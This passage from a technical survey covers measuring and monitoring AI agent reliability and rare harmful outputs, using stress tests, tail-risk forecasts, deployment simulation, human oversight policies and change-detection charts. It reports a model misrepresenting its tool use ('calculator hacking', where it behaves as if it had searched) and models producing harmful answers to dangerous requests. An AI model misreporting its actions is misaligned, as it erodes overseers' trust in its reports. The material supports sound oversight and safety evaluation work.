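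All of these certificates depend on the assumption that at every point in the deployment, whatever has happened before, the chance of passing the next milestone is no higher than it was in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and the tests do not check it. It fails if the agent improves with practice, or if the situations it reaches by itself are easier than the ones the tester prepared. They cite earlier work that found milestone-based estimates can understate how often agents complete the whole task. The model also excludes shortcuts that skip a milestone.

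Limiting the average success rate is not enough to limit the risk of a whole campaign, because attempts can share a cause. Suppose that in 1% of campaigns the agent's memory is corrupted and every attempt succeeds, while in the other 99% every attempt fails. A tester who starts a new campaign for each attempt would measure a success rate of 1% at each of two milestones. Multiplying the two rates gives a 0.01% chance of passing both milestones in two attempts, but the true chance is 1%. The retailer's agent learns from past conversations, so the transport assumption is hard to defend without separate evidence about its memory.

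### Repeating the same request

A tester can estimate a small failure rate by repeating requests as well as by adding new ones. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) adapts this idea from the stress testing of electronics. The tester sends a model the same request many times and estimates the failure rate $p$ as the share of answers that are unsafe or incoherent. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random, brings out failures sooner, much as heat does in a circuit board.

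Broadwater tested models on about 90 requests from 18 risk categories of AIR-BENCH, a safety benchmark. In one part of the study, each model answered every request three times at temperature zero, as in an ordinary benchmark. In another, it answered the same requests many more times at temperatures of up to 0.8. Models with similar scores on the short test failed at substantially different rates when the requests were repeated many more times.

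Forecasting a deployment's risk from such a rate takes some care. Broadwater's definition of failure includes gibberish, which may annoy a customer without endangering anyone. The requests were also chosen for their risk, so an operator needs to know how often its own customers send similar ones. Broadwater treats repeated answers as independent but warns that shared model state or temporary service problems can make them correlated, which would make the stated uncertainty too small.

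### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Repetition alone is too slow for very rare failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate them from near misses. They measure each test request's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. If request $i$ has elicitation probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one bad response to $n$ requests is

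$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

This is the earlier formula with a separate failure rate for each request. Much of the risk often comes from a few requests with unusually high failure rates, which a small test set is likely to miss. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate from the highest failure rates they observed.

Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one request in $n$ exceeds. For many distributions, extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts that $-\ln Q(n)$ shrinks by a constant factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. Suppose $-\ln Q(n)$ is 8 for 100 requests and 4 for 1,000, which correspond to probabilities of 0.03% and 1.8%. If the pattern holds, $-\ln Q(n)$ should be 2 for 10,000 requests, so the worst of them would produce the behaviour about 14% of the time. In practice, the method fits a straight line to the ten highest scores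 in the test set, after taking logarithms twice.

Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, which included test sets of only 100 requests, 72% were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by a factor of roughly 3,000 or more on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these misses were small in absolute terms.

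The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the scores. A forecast that is too low would falsely reassure an operator. When 1,000 test requests were used to forecast the chance of at least one bad output among up to 500,000 requests, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

The deployments in these experiments were at most a thousand times the size of the test set, and the requests in both came from the same source. The method doesn't account for customers who start asking for different things. It also depends on only ten scores, so a slightly different test set can change the forecast considerably.

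Another weakness was how the elicitation probabilities were measured. To save computing time, most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, although a model can phrase the same instructions in many ways. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the probability of any harmful answer. They alter a model's internal activations to make it less safe, sample from this altered version and correct for the difference. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original, they count it as a thousandth of an answer. For example, 100 such answers in 1,000 samples give an estimated rate of 1 in 10,000 for the original model.

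This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights, so a retailer that rents a model from a vendor could not use it.

Angell and colleagues also show that testing a single answer per request can greatly understate risk. They sent five small open models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the models' safety training. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when the model answered each request 10,000 times at random, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Another model, Phi-4, had about a 1-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but one paraphrase of the question raised this to 19%. Testing only one wording of each request can therefore give a badly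 wrong estimate of the risk when customers phrase requests in their own way.

### Forecasts from real traffic

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested models on past conversations instead of invented requests. They cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A language model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers graded real conversations in the same way and compared the rates of misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments.

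The predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a high correlation is easy to achieve because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. A harder test is whether the simulation predicts better than assuming that the previous model's rates will continue. For GPT-5.4 it did so in 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better than that of the assumption. The simulation was more useful when rates changed. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

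The simulation's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. In 182,500 replies, that means 64 expected cases instead of 3. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between their simulation and the production system. They estimate that without such differences, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

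A retailer could use the same approach before the vendor's next update by replaying last month's conversations with the new model. The tools make this difficult because the new model may look up an order that the old one did not, and it should not issue real refunds during a test. OpenAI's researchers had another language model imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by their colleagues. When this simulator had access to the original session, the code and records of earlier tool calls, a language model asked to pick the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. When the simulator lacked this information, the judging model chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time.

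Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of 1 million conversations will probably miss a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million (the chance of seeing it is about 10%). They also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more within one deployment than between successive models, although changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this. An operator that multiplies a single measured rate by a year's volume is assuming that the rate stays constant, which may not be true in real deployments.

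### Reliability over repeated runs

Two agents with the same success rate can differ in how consistently they complete each task. Suppose both succeed in 80% of test runs. Agent A always succeeds on four out of five tasks and always fails on the rest, while agent B has an 80% chance on every task. τ-bench uses a measure called pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all $k$ runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. For five runs, it is 80% for agent A but only 33% for agent B. The similarly named pass@k, the chance of at least one success in $k$ runs, is 80% for agent A and over 99.9% for agent B. An operator who reads pass@k as a measure of reliability would choose the less consistent agent.

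A deployment mostly consists of different tasks, though. If five customers arrive with randomly chosen requests, the chance that all five get what they need is 33% with either agent. Agent A's advantage is that its failures are all of one kind, so the retailer can send those requests to an employee once it has identified the kind.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* uses outcome consistency to measure how consistently an agent succeeds or fails when it repeats the same task. If an agent succeeds in a share $\hat p_t$ of its runs on task $t$, it scores $(2\hat p_t-1)^2$ on that task, and its final score is the average over tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails on each task scores 1. An agent that succeeds at random half the time would score 0 with unlimited runs, but about 0.2 with the five runs per task that the Princeton researchers used.

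This is one of twelve measures, which they group under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Robustness concerns how well an agent copes with tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions. Predictability asks whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. The safety score is

$$1-\Pr(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity of a violation}.$$

An agent that commits the most severe possible violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a violation a quarter as severe in 4% of tasks. The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averages hide rare disasters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the severity of agents' failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most are harmless but a few are catastrophic. For agents that keep a memory or act on outside systems, it also recommends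 measuring recoverability and governability, which roughly mean whether an operator can undo damage and stay in control.

The Princeton researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistant tasks and on 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. Over that period, reliability improved only slightly on the assistant tasks and moderately on customer service. Consistency remained low, and smaller models often matched or exceeded larger ones. Most models handled simulated tool failures well but could still fail when a request was reworded. In customer service, the newest models broke the rules least often, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The retailer cannot infer from these results how its own agent would do, because the study used only 26 customer service tasks and one software setup for each benchmark.

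### The agent together with its overseers

An agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant to an employee who checks its work and still be unacceptable on its own. The retailer therefore needs to know how reliable the agent and its reviewers are together. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, from the company Scale AI, propose a way to measure this. An oversight policy, written $\pi$, specifies when a person steps in. Each policy gives the combined system a reliability $R(\pi)$, the expected share of tasks it completes successfully, and a cost $C(\pi)$, which includes the reviewers' time. The operator sets a target $Y$ and looks for the policy that solves

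$$\min_\pi C(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(\pi) \ge Y.$$

After choosing a policy, the operator freezes it and tests it on cases that were not used to choose it. The policy qualifies only if the results statistically support the claim that it meets the target.

Chatrath and colleagues applied the method to 750 audits of hospital records, using 16 agent systems. In one audit, the agent must decide whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. It gives a verdict and a confidence level, and the oversight policy either accepts the verdict or passes the case to a clinician. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was slightly more accurate than Sonnet 5, at 72.8% against 72.5%. But to qualify at a target of 76%, the system with GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases, compared with 29.6% for the one with Sonnet 5, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 audits.

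The retailer can make a similar calculation with the monitor from the first section, which flags 18 of the day's 500 conversations, including 8 of the 10 bad ones. If employees check these 18 before any money moves and correct every mistake, 2 bad conversations a day remain. The success rate rises from 98% to 99.6%, and expected failures over the year fall from 3,650 to 730. Checking 18 randomly chosen conversations a day would find a bad one only about every third day. But if employees notice only 80% of the mistakes in the flagged conversations, about 1,300 failures a year remain.

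The method behind a qualified policy assumes that the test cases are independent draws from the work the agent will do, an assumption that would fail if the retailer's customers or policies changed. The target is normally an average, although an operator can add a limit on severe losses. Employees may also miss the same errors as the agent. If the product database contains the wrong price, an employee who checks a refund against that database will approve the same mistake.

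## Detecting change in a stream of work that has no end

Employees who check flagged conversations can correct individual mistakes, but the retailer also has to notice when the agent starts making more of them. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, a position paper without experiments, Xie (2026) argues that deployment changes the question from whether one answer is good to "Has the system's behavior changed?" To answer it, an operator reduces each completed task to a number and watches for a lasting shift in those numbers.

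The simplest number to track is a flag, which is 1 if a task draws a warning and 0 if it does not. The warning could be a customer's complaint or a low score from a verifier. Some tasks draw warnings even when the agent is working normally, so the monitor has to detect when warnings become more frequent.

### Why a test for one task cannot keep running

Suppose a task is flagged with probability 0.2 in normal operation and 0.6 after the agent's memory goes bad, the same probabilities a low score had in the kettle example. Each flag then multiplies the likelihood ratio $M$ by 3, as before, and each unflagged task multiplies it by 0.5. But the monitor now carries $M$ over from one customer to the next instead of resetting it.

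A hundred normal tasks typically contain 20 flags, so $M$ falls to $3^{20} \times 0.5^{80}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-15}$. After the memory goes bad, ten tasks typically contain six flags and multiply $M$ by about 46. At that rate, $M$ takes about 88 tasks to return to 1 and another 8 to reach the alarm threshold of 20, about 96 in all.

Every normal task before a fault adds about 0.88 tasks to the delay in detecting it. If the agent works well for 100 days before the fault appears, the alarm comes about 88 days after the fault. The delay grows because $M$ compares an agent that is always normal with one that was faulty from its first task, and a long good record is overwhelming evidence against a fault from the first task. Ville's inequality still limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% over the whole deployment.

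### The cumulative-sum chart

Factories faced this problem long before AI. The Shewhart chart, one of the earliest tools of industrial quality control, compares only the latest observation with a limit. Applied to single flags, it would raise an alarm at every flag or never. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from past observations, a method now called the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), Page wanted a scheme that was easy to use and performed well, and did not try to prove it optimal.

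Let $f_0(x)$ be the probability of observation $x$ in normal operation and $f_1(x)$ its probability after the change. The chart starts at $W_0 = 0$ and updates after every task:

$$W_n = \max\left(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ln\frac{f_1(X_n)}{f_0(X_n)}\right).$$

The procedure raises an alarm when $W_n$ reaches a threshold $b$. In the example, a flag adds $\ln 3 = 1.10$ and an unflagged task subtracts 0.69, but $W_n$ never falls below zero. Suppose two unflagged tasks are followed by a flag, two more unflagged tasks and three flags in a row. $W_n$ stays at 0 for the first two tasks, rises to 1.10, drops to 0.41 and then 0, and climbs to 1.10, 2.20 and 3.30.

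*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) explains that $W_n$ is the largest log-likelihood ratio over all possible starting points of the change. The chart thus estimates when the trouble began and excludes the good record before that point. With $b = \ln 50{,}000 = 10.8$, it raises an alarm about 28 tasks after the memory goes bad, whether the agent had worked well for 100 tasks or for 100,000.

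In return, the retailer has to accept that the chart will eventually raise a false alarm, because after each return to zero it could climb past the threshold by chance. Statisticians therefore measure its average run length, the expected number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. A threshold of $\ln 50{,}000$ guarantees an average run length of at least 50,000 tasks, which is 100 days at the retailer's volume.

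### How quickly an alarm can come

The delay depends on how much evidence each task provides after the change. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures this as the average log-likelihood ratio under the new behaviour:

$$D(f_1 \,\|\, f_0) = \sum_x f_1(x) \ln\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}.$$

For a flag whose rate rises from $p_0$ to $p_1$, it equals

$$p_1 \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (1-p_1)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}.$$

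After the change, $W$ rises by $D$ per task on average. A chart with a threshold of $\ln\gamma$ therefore needs about $\ln\gamma / D$ tasks. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, showed that Page's chart is close to the best possible. As *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, states the result, the shortest achievable delay for an average run length of $\gamma$ approaches

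$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{D(f_1 \,\|\, f_0)}$$

as $\gamma$ grows. Lorden measured delay in what *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) calls the "worst-worst-case": the change comes at the worst moment, after the least favourable observations. For a cumulative-sum chart, this means that $W$ is at zero when the trouble starts.

In the retailer's deployment, a flag rate of 20% would be unusually high. Suppose instead that 1% of conversations draw a flag in normal operation and that this rises to 3%. The divergence is only 0.0132, so the delay is about 10.8/0.0132 = 820 tasks, or 1.6 days. The formula gives these delays for other changes, all with an average run length of 50,000 tasks:

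| Flag rate before and after | Divergence per task | Delay in tasks | Delay at 500 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 60% | 0.38 | 28 | about 1 hour |
| 1% to 10% | 0.14 | 75 | about 4 hours |
| 1% to 3% | 0.013 | 820 | 1.6 days |
| 1% to 2% | 0.0039 | 2,800 | 5.5 days |
| 1% to 1.5% | 0.0011 | 9,900 | 20 days |

Small changes take many tasks to detect, but a longer run length adds little to the delay. Increasing the run length tenfold, from 100 to 1,000 days, adds only $\ln 10 / D$ = 175 tasks, or about eight hours, to the delay for a rise from 1% to 3%. The delays also assume that every conversation is checked and either flagged or not. If the only flags come from employees who review 20 conversations a day, 820 tasks take 41 days.

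Lorden's formula is exact only in the limit of very long run lengths, and it approaches that limit slowly when flags are rare. By a closer approximation, a chart for detecting a rise from 1% to 3% with a threshold of $\ln 50{,}000$ has an average run length of nearly 8 million tasks, or more than 40 years, which is much stricter than the retailer asked for. Lowering the threshold to about $\ln 320$ would cut the run length to 50,000 tasks and the delay to about 390, but it would leave little room for error in the estimate of the normal flag rate. If that rate were really 1.5% instead of 1%, false alarms would come every eight or nine days instead of every 100.

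Real detectors can also fall well short of the theoretical limit. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) applied Lorden's formula to detecting when a language model starts to make things up. From 33 measurements per token, Itkin estimated a divergence of 3.5, which implies a minimum delay of $\ln 100 / 3.5$ = 1.3 tokens at one false alarm per 100 tokens. The best detectors caught fewer than a third of the onsets, and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch those. With the misses included, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens.

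Itkin attributes most of this gap to the detector's score, which used less than a quarter of the information in the measurements. The 1.3-token figure is uncertain because it comes from a simple bell-curve model that fits the measurements badly. A chart built on the same model took 41 tokens.

The unit used for the false alarm rate also mattered. The texts averaged about 120 tokens, so one false alarm per 100 tokens is slightly more than one per text. To get a false alarm in only one text out of 100, an operator would need a rate of about one per 12,000 tokens. The retailer can confuse units in the same way if its contract with a monitoring company promises a 1% false alarm rate without specifying whether that is per step, per conversation or per day.

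Detection delays also vary widely, which an average doesn't show. Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, simulated groups of learning agents, some of which broke the rules on purpose. The agents were not language models. The median detection delay was 71 steps, but a quarter of the delays were longer than 177 steps.

### "Probably never" and "this rarely"

With a likelihood ratio and a threshold of 20, the chance of ever having a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the deployment lasts. A cumulative-sum chart instead limits how often false alarms occur. With an average run length of 50,000 tasks, the retailer should expect up to three or four a year.

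The stronger promise does not have to mean 88 days of delay. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, point out that a monitor can start a new test at every task and still keep the promise, as long as the tests' starting weights add up to no more than 1. For example, the test that starts at task $j$ could begin with a weight of $1/(j(j+1))$ instead of 1. A test that starts after 50,000 tasks then begins at about one in 2.5 billion and has to climb from there to 20.

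For a flag rate that rises from 20% to 60%, the approximate delays are:

| Monitor | Promise about false alarms | Change after 100 tasks | Change after 50,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One likelihood ratio | At most a 5% chance of any | 96 tasks | 44,000 tasks |
| New tests with shrinking weights | At most a 5% chance of any | 32 tasks | 65 tasks |
| Cumulative-sum chart | At least 50,000 tasks on average | 28 tasks | 28 tasks |

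With shrinking weights, the delay grows without limit, in proportion to the logarithm of the deployment's age. For a rise from 1% to 3% after 100 days, the delay would be about 3.7 days, compared with 1.6 for the cumulative-sum chart. The retailer would serve customers badly for about two more days but would be less likely ever to investigate a false alarm.

That could be worthwhile if an alarm shuts the agent down and leaves thousands of customers without help. If an alarm only means that an employee spends an hour reading conversations, earlier detection is worth a few false alarms a year. The stronger guarantee also covers only a single run of the monitor. If the retailer restarts it after each of four model updates, the chance of at least one false alarm across the five runs can be as high as 25%.

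### Change detection without known distributions

The cumulative-sum chart requires the retailer to specify the flag rates before and after the change, and the standard theory also assumes that tasks are independent. Shin and colleagues developed a method they call an e-detector, whose false alarm guarantee requires neither specified rates nor independent tasks.

Suppose the retailer bets one new dollar at every task and leaves all earlier winnings in play. The bets are fair or unfavourable as long as the agent behaves acceptably. Whatever rule the retailer uses to stop, its expected balance cannot exceed the expected number of dollars it has paid in. This is the definition of an e-detector. It is a nonnegative quantity $M_n$ for which, if nothing changes,

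$$\mathbb{E}[M_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}[\tau]$$

at every stopping time $\tau$. If the monitor raises an alarm when $M$ reaches 50,000, the balance at that moment is at least 50,000 dollars. The expected number of tasks before the alarm must therefore also be at least 50,000. The same inequality limits early false alarms: the chance of one in the first 5,000 tasks is at most 5,000/50,000, or 10%.

Each task multiplies the balance by an e-value $L_n$, which averages at most 1 while the agent behaves acceptably. For example, a flag could multiply it by 3 and an unflagged task by 0.98 (more exactly, 0.97/0.99). If the current chance of a flag is $q$, the expected factor is

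$$3q + 0.98(1-q),$$

which is at most 1 whenever $q$ is at most 1%. The retailer does not have to know $q$ or assume that it is constant. The chance of a flag can depend on the hour, the customer or earlier conversations, and the guarantee still holds if it never exceeds 1%.

There are two common ways to update the balance:

$$M_n = L_n\,(M_{n-1}+1) \qquad \text{or} \qquad M_n = L_n\max(M_{n-1},1).$$

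The update on the left adds up all the bets and gives the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure. The one on the right keeps only the most successful bet and gives a cumulative-sum chart without the logarithm. At the same threshold, the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure raises an alarm at least as early as the chart, and Shin and colleagues recommend it when normal behaviour may vary.

When flags are rare, the difference between the sum and the maximum is large. If the normal rate is exactly 1%, the sum's average run length equals the expected value of the sum at the alarm. With a threshold of 50,000, that is between 50,000 and about 150,000 tasks, because a single flag can at most triple the sum. At the same threshold, the maximum has an average run length of nearly 8 million tasks. The sum detects a rise to 3% in roughly 500 tasks, without the retailer having to fine-tune the threshold.

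Shin and colleagues demonstrated the method on the scores of a basketball team, the Cleveland Cavaliers. They assumed only that, before the change, the team's average margin was at most minus one point and no game's margin exceeded 80 points. They wanted to detect a rise in the average to more than plus one. With a guaranteed average run length of 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons, the e-detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team.

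An e-detector's guarantee covers only false alarms. How quickly it detects a change depends on how well the bets match that change. The factors 3 and 0.98 suit a rise to 3%, but at any flag rate below about 1.8%, they shrink a typical bet. With these factors and a threshold of 50,000, a cumulative-sum chart would take more than two months on average to detect a rise from 1% to 1.5%, while a chart designed for that rise would take about 20 days.

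The retailer can prepare for rises of different sizes by averaging several e-detectors, since any weighted average of e-detectors is also an e-detector. It could average three designed for rises to 1.5%, 2% and 3%, and raise an alarm when the average reaches 50,000. In the worst case, two of them contribute almost nothing, so the third has to reach 150,000. For a rise to 3%, this adds about $\ln 3 / D$ = 83 tasks to the delay.

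### Many monitors at once

A retailer will want to track more than one kind of flag, and might have 20 monitors that read every conversation for problems such as wrong refunds, rude replies and skipped identity checks. If each monitor has an average run length of 50,000 tasks, one of them could raise a false alarm every 2,500 tasks, or every five days.

Raising each threshold from 50,000 to 1 million restores the overall run length of at least 50,000, but adds about $\ln 20 / D$ = 230 tasks to the delay in detecting a rise from 1% to 3%. Averaging the 20 e-detectors and raising an alarm when the average reaches 50,000 is at least as fast. By the time one monitor reaches 1 million, the average has reached 50,000, and it gets there sooner if several monitors rise together. The guarantee holds even if the monitors depend on each other, as they will when they run on the same conversations.

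Running several monitors requires no correction if each conversation goes to only one of them. Suppose the retailer sells 20 product lines that each produce 25 conversations a day, and gives each line its own e-detector with a threshold of 50,000. Together the 20 monitors still receive only one new dollar per conversation, so the average run length for the whole shop remains at least 50,000 conversations.

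Splitting the stream also makes local faults easier to detect. If the flag rate for kettles rises from 1% to 3% and nothing else changes, the rate for the whole shop rises only to 1.1%. By Lorden's formula, a single monitor for the shop would need more than a year to detect this. A monitor for kettles would need about 820 conversations, or 33 days. That is still slow because there are only 25 kettle conversations a day, and no rule for combining the monitors can get more evidence from them than they contain.

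### False alarms from drift detectors

Many operators of machine-learning systems use drift detectors instead of these charts. A drift detector compares a recent batch of data with a reference set and raises an alarm if the two look different. When the test is repeated every day, false alarms accumulate. If the batches are independent, a daily test with a 5% false alarm rate has an average run length of only 20 days, so it raises a false alarm about every 20 days even when nothing has changed.

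Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured how often five detectors raise alarms when nothing has changed. The study used census records with 14 features, such as age, rather than data from agents. On each of 30 simulated days, Singh drew a random batch from the same data as the reference set, so every alarm was false. The batches ranged from 50 to 500 records, and Singh repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

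The most alarm-prone detector was the population stability index, which is common in credit scoring. It sorts values into bins and compares the share of records in each bin with the reference. Singh used ten bins and the usual industry threshold of 0.2. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, was much quieter. So was adversarial validation, in which a classifier tries to tell the new batch from the reference. The table gives the average number of days with a false alarm, out of 30:

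| Records per day | Population stability index | Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | Adversarial validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

In a batch of 50, each of ten equal bins should contain five records, so a chance difference of two or three records looks like a large shift. The threshold of 0.2 is not adjusted for batch size. A retailer that applied the index to all 500 daily conversations might get few false alarms, but with the same settings it could get one almost every day from the 25 conversations about kettles.

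A detector that raises few false alarms can still miss real changes. Singh also shifted the age feature by 5 to 20 years, phasing the shift in over ten days. The two remaining detectors use kernels, functions that measure the similarity between records. One of them, maximum mean discrepancy, raised almost no false alarms but missed every shift. The other, least-squares density difference, detected the 20-year shift on 74% of the days with drift. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detected it on 90% of those days and the 5-year shift on 30%. Its first alarm came, on average, two days after the 20-year shift began and 7.4 days after the 5-year shift began.

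Singh's detailed results list the same false alarm counts with and without a Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error rate by the number of tests. They therefore do not support Singh's conclusion that the correction substantially reduces false alarms. An uncorrected 5% test on each of 14 independent features would raise a false alarm on about half of all days, far more often than the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test did. The software may have applied a correction in both versions, so the experiment is better evidence about batch size than about corrections.

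### Counting tasks or counting seconds

Some monitors give old evidence less weight as time passes. *Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) shows that this can fail for agents because the time between their actions varies widely. Its monitor keeps a score that rises when a coding agent runs into trouble and decays with a half-life of 150 seconds. The monitor raises an alarm whenever the score is at least 0.7.

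Modgil replayed 20 recorded debugging runs, changing only the gaps between the agent's actions. With gaps of one second or less, the score crossed the threshold in every run and stayed above it, so the monitor sounded almost constantly. The score crossed in only one run with gaps of 60 seconds, and in none with gaps of 150 seconds or more. The score decays between actions, losing almost none of its excess over the resting level in one second but about a quarter of it in 60 seconds.

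In five live runs with a small model, the median gap was 1.5 seconds, which would keep this monitor in constant alarm. A corrected version of the paper limits that conclusion to the set-up it measured. It mentions a companion study in which larger models acted more slowly and the monitor received too little evidence to get stuck in alarm.

A cumulative-sum chart that counts errors per action gave the same alarms at every speed because its formula does not contain time. But it kept sounding after it first crossed its threshold, typically giving 26 alarms in runs of 25 to 59 actions. Modgil got rid of the repeats in the decaying monitor by having it sound only when the score rose past 0.7, and not again until the score had dropped below 0.5. This version sounded at most three times per run.

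The retailer faces the same choice. A monitor that averages flags over the last 24 hours covers 500 conversations on an ordinary day but perhaps 1,500 in December. Averaging over a fixed number of conversations keeps the amount of evidence per decision constant, but staff then get false alarms more often when volume rises. With an average run length of 50,000 conversations, they would get a false alarm about every 100 days on average at the normal volume and every 33 days at the December volume.

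### Planned updates and moving baselines

All of these monitors compare the agent with a baseline, but the retailer often changes the agent's behaviour on purpose. When it extends the return window to 60 days, the agent should approve more refunds. A chart that still uses the old refund rate as its baseline will raise an alarm. The change it detects is statistically real, but the alarm is useless to the staff.

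One remedy is to update the baseline continuously, for example by comparing each week with the previous four. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this in a simulation of five language-model agents that learn from one another. Some of the questions they exchange have answers that change over time. With a fixed baseline, the monitor raised repeated alarms because the agents were learning the new answers, as they should. A moving baseline avoided most of these alarms and still clearly showed a sudden fault, but a gradual fault mostly stayed within the alarm limits.

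A moving baseline eventually absorbs any lasting change. Helm and colleagues prove that a shift is visible only for the length of the window that defines the baseline, after which the alarm rate returns to its earlier level. A cumulative-sum chart that measures deviations from a moving baseline has the same limit, although it can accumulate evidence while the shift enters the window. The proof assumes independent readings with a stable distribution, which their own simulation does not satisfy. They conjecture that no monitor can tolerate all legitimate learning and also catch every slow fault.

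Suppose the retailer's flag rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a month, from 1% in January to 2.2% a year later. A monitor that compares each week with the average of the previous four would measure a rise of about 0.06 points. The weekly rate varies by about 0.17 points from chance alone, so the monitor would probably never detect the change. A monitor that compares each week with January would measure a rise of 1.2 points after a year, about seven times the usual weekly variation.

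Another remedy is to keep the baseline fixed between planned updates and set a new one after each. This protects against slow drift, but each new baseline is imprecise at first. From the first 1,500 conversations after an update, the retailer can estimate a flag rate of 1% only to within about half a percentage point. Narrowing this to 0.2 points takes about 10,000 conversations, or 20 days. If the update introduced a fault, the new baseline will include it. Unannounced updates are a further problem, and Zhang and Esposito could not rule one out in their interviewing agent.

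The retailer can avoid estimating a new baseline each time by deciding in advance what flag rate it will accept. It could build an e-detector to test whether more than 1.5% of conversations are flagged, regardless of the agent's current rate. An update that moves the rate from 1% to 1.3% then requires no adjustment, and slow drift cannot move the limit. However, a higher limit slows detection. By Lorden's formula, detecting a rise to 3% takes about 1,800 tasks with a limit of 1.5%, compared with 820 with a limit of 1%. The detector would also miss a doubling of the flag rate from 0.5% to 1%, so a second monitor with a recent baseline is still useful for sudden changes.

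An alarm after an update also affects the monitors of single tasks. Xie notes that when a system enters a new regime, the operator may have to suspend old calibration guarantees and rebuild them. Until the retailer has collected new labels, it cannot rely on the false alarm limit it set for individual conversations. A change in the flag rate may not mean that the agent got worse. If the new model writes longer replies and the verifier scores long replies lower, flags will become more frequent even though customers receive the same refunds as before.

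## Monitoring when nobody says whether the work succeeded

A change in the flag rate shows the retailer that something is different, but not whether customers got the right refunds. Nobody checks most conversations, and the right answer may be hard to define. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that one request can have several acceptable answers, and that these may depend on who asked. They add that a conventional program typically raises an error where it fails, whereas an agent can fail silently and go on to a wrong or unsafe result.

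The retailer therefore has to use proxy signals, such as a verifier's scores, in place of the missing labels. A proxy signal is informative only as long as its link to the outcome stays the same.

### Two worlds with identical logs

When the retailer's agent issues a refund, it sends a command to a payment provider, which replies "accepted". Staff previously checked a sample of accepted refunds and found that 0.5% never reached the customer. Suppose the provider then installs new software. In world A the loss rate stays at 0.5%, and in world B it rises to 5%. The provider still replies "accepted" every time in both worlds, so the agent writes the same confirmations, the verifier gives the same scores, and the logs are identical.

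The logs are identical in both worlds, so a monitor that reads only the logs has the same chance of raising an alarm in each. If that chance is at most 5% in world A, where an alarm would be false, it is also at most 5% in world B, where one refund in 20 is missing. Collecting more logs does not help, because those would be identical too.

In general, if $x$ stands for everything the log of a task contains, the failure rate is

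$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_x p(x)\,\Pr(\text{failure} \mid x).$$

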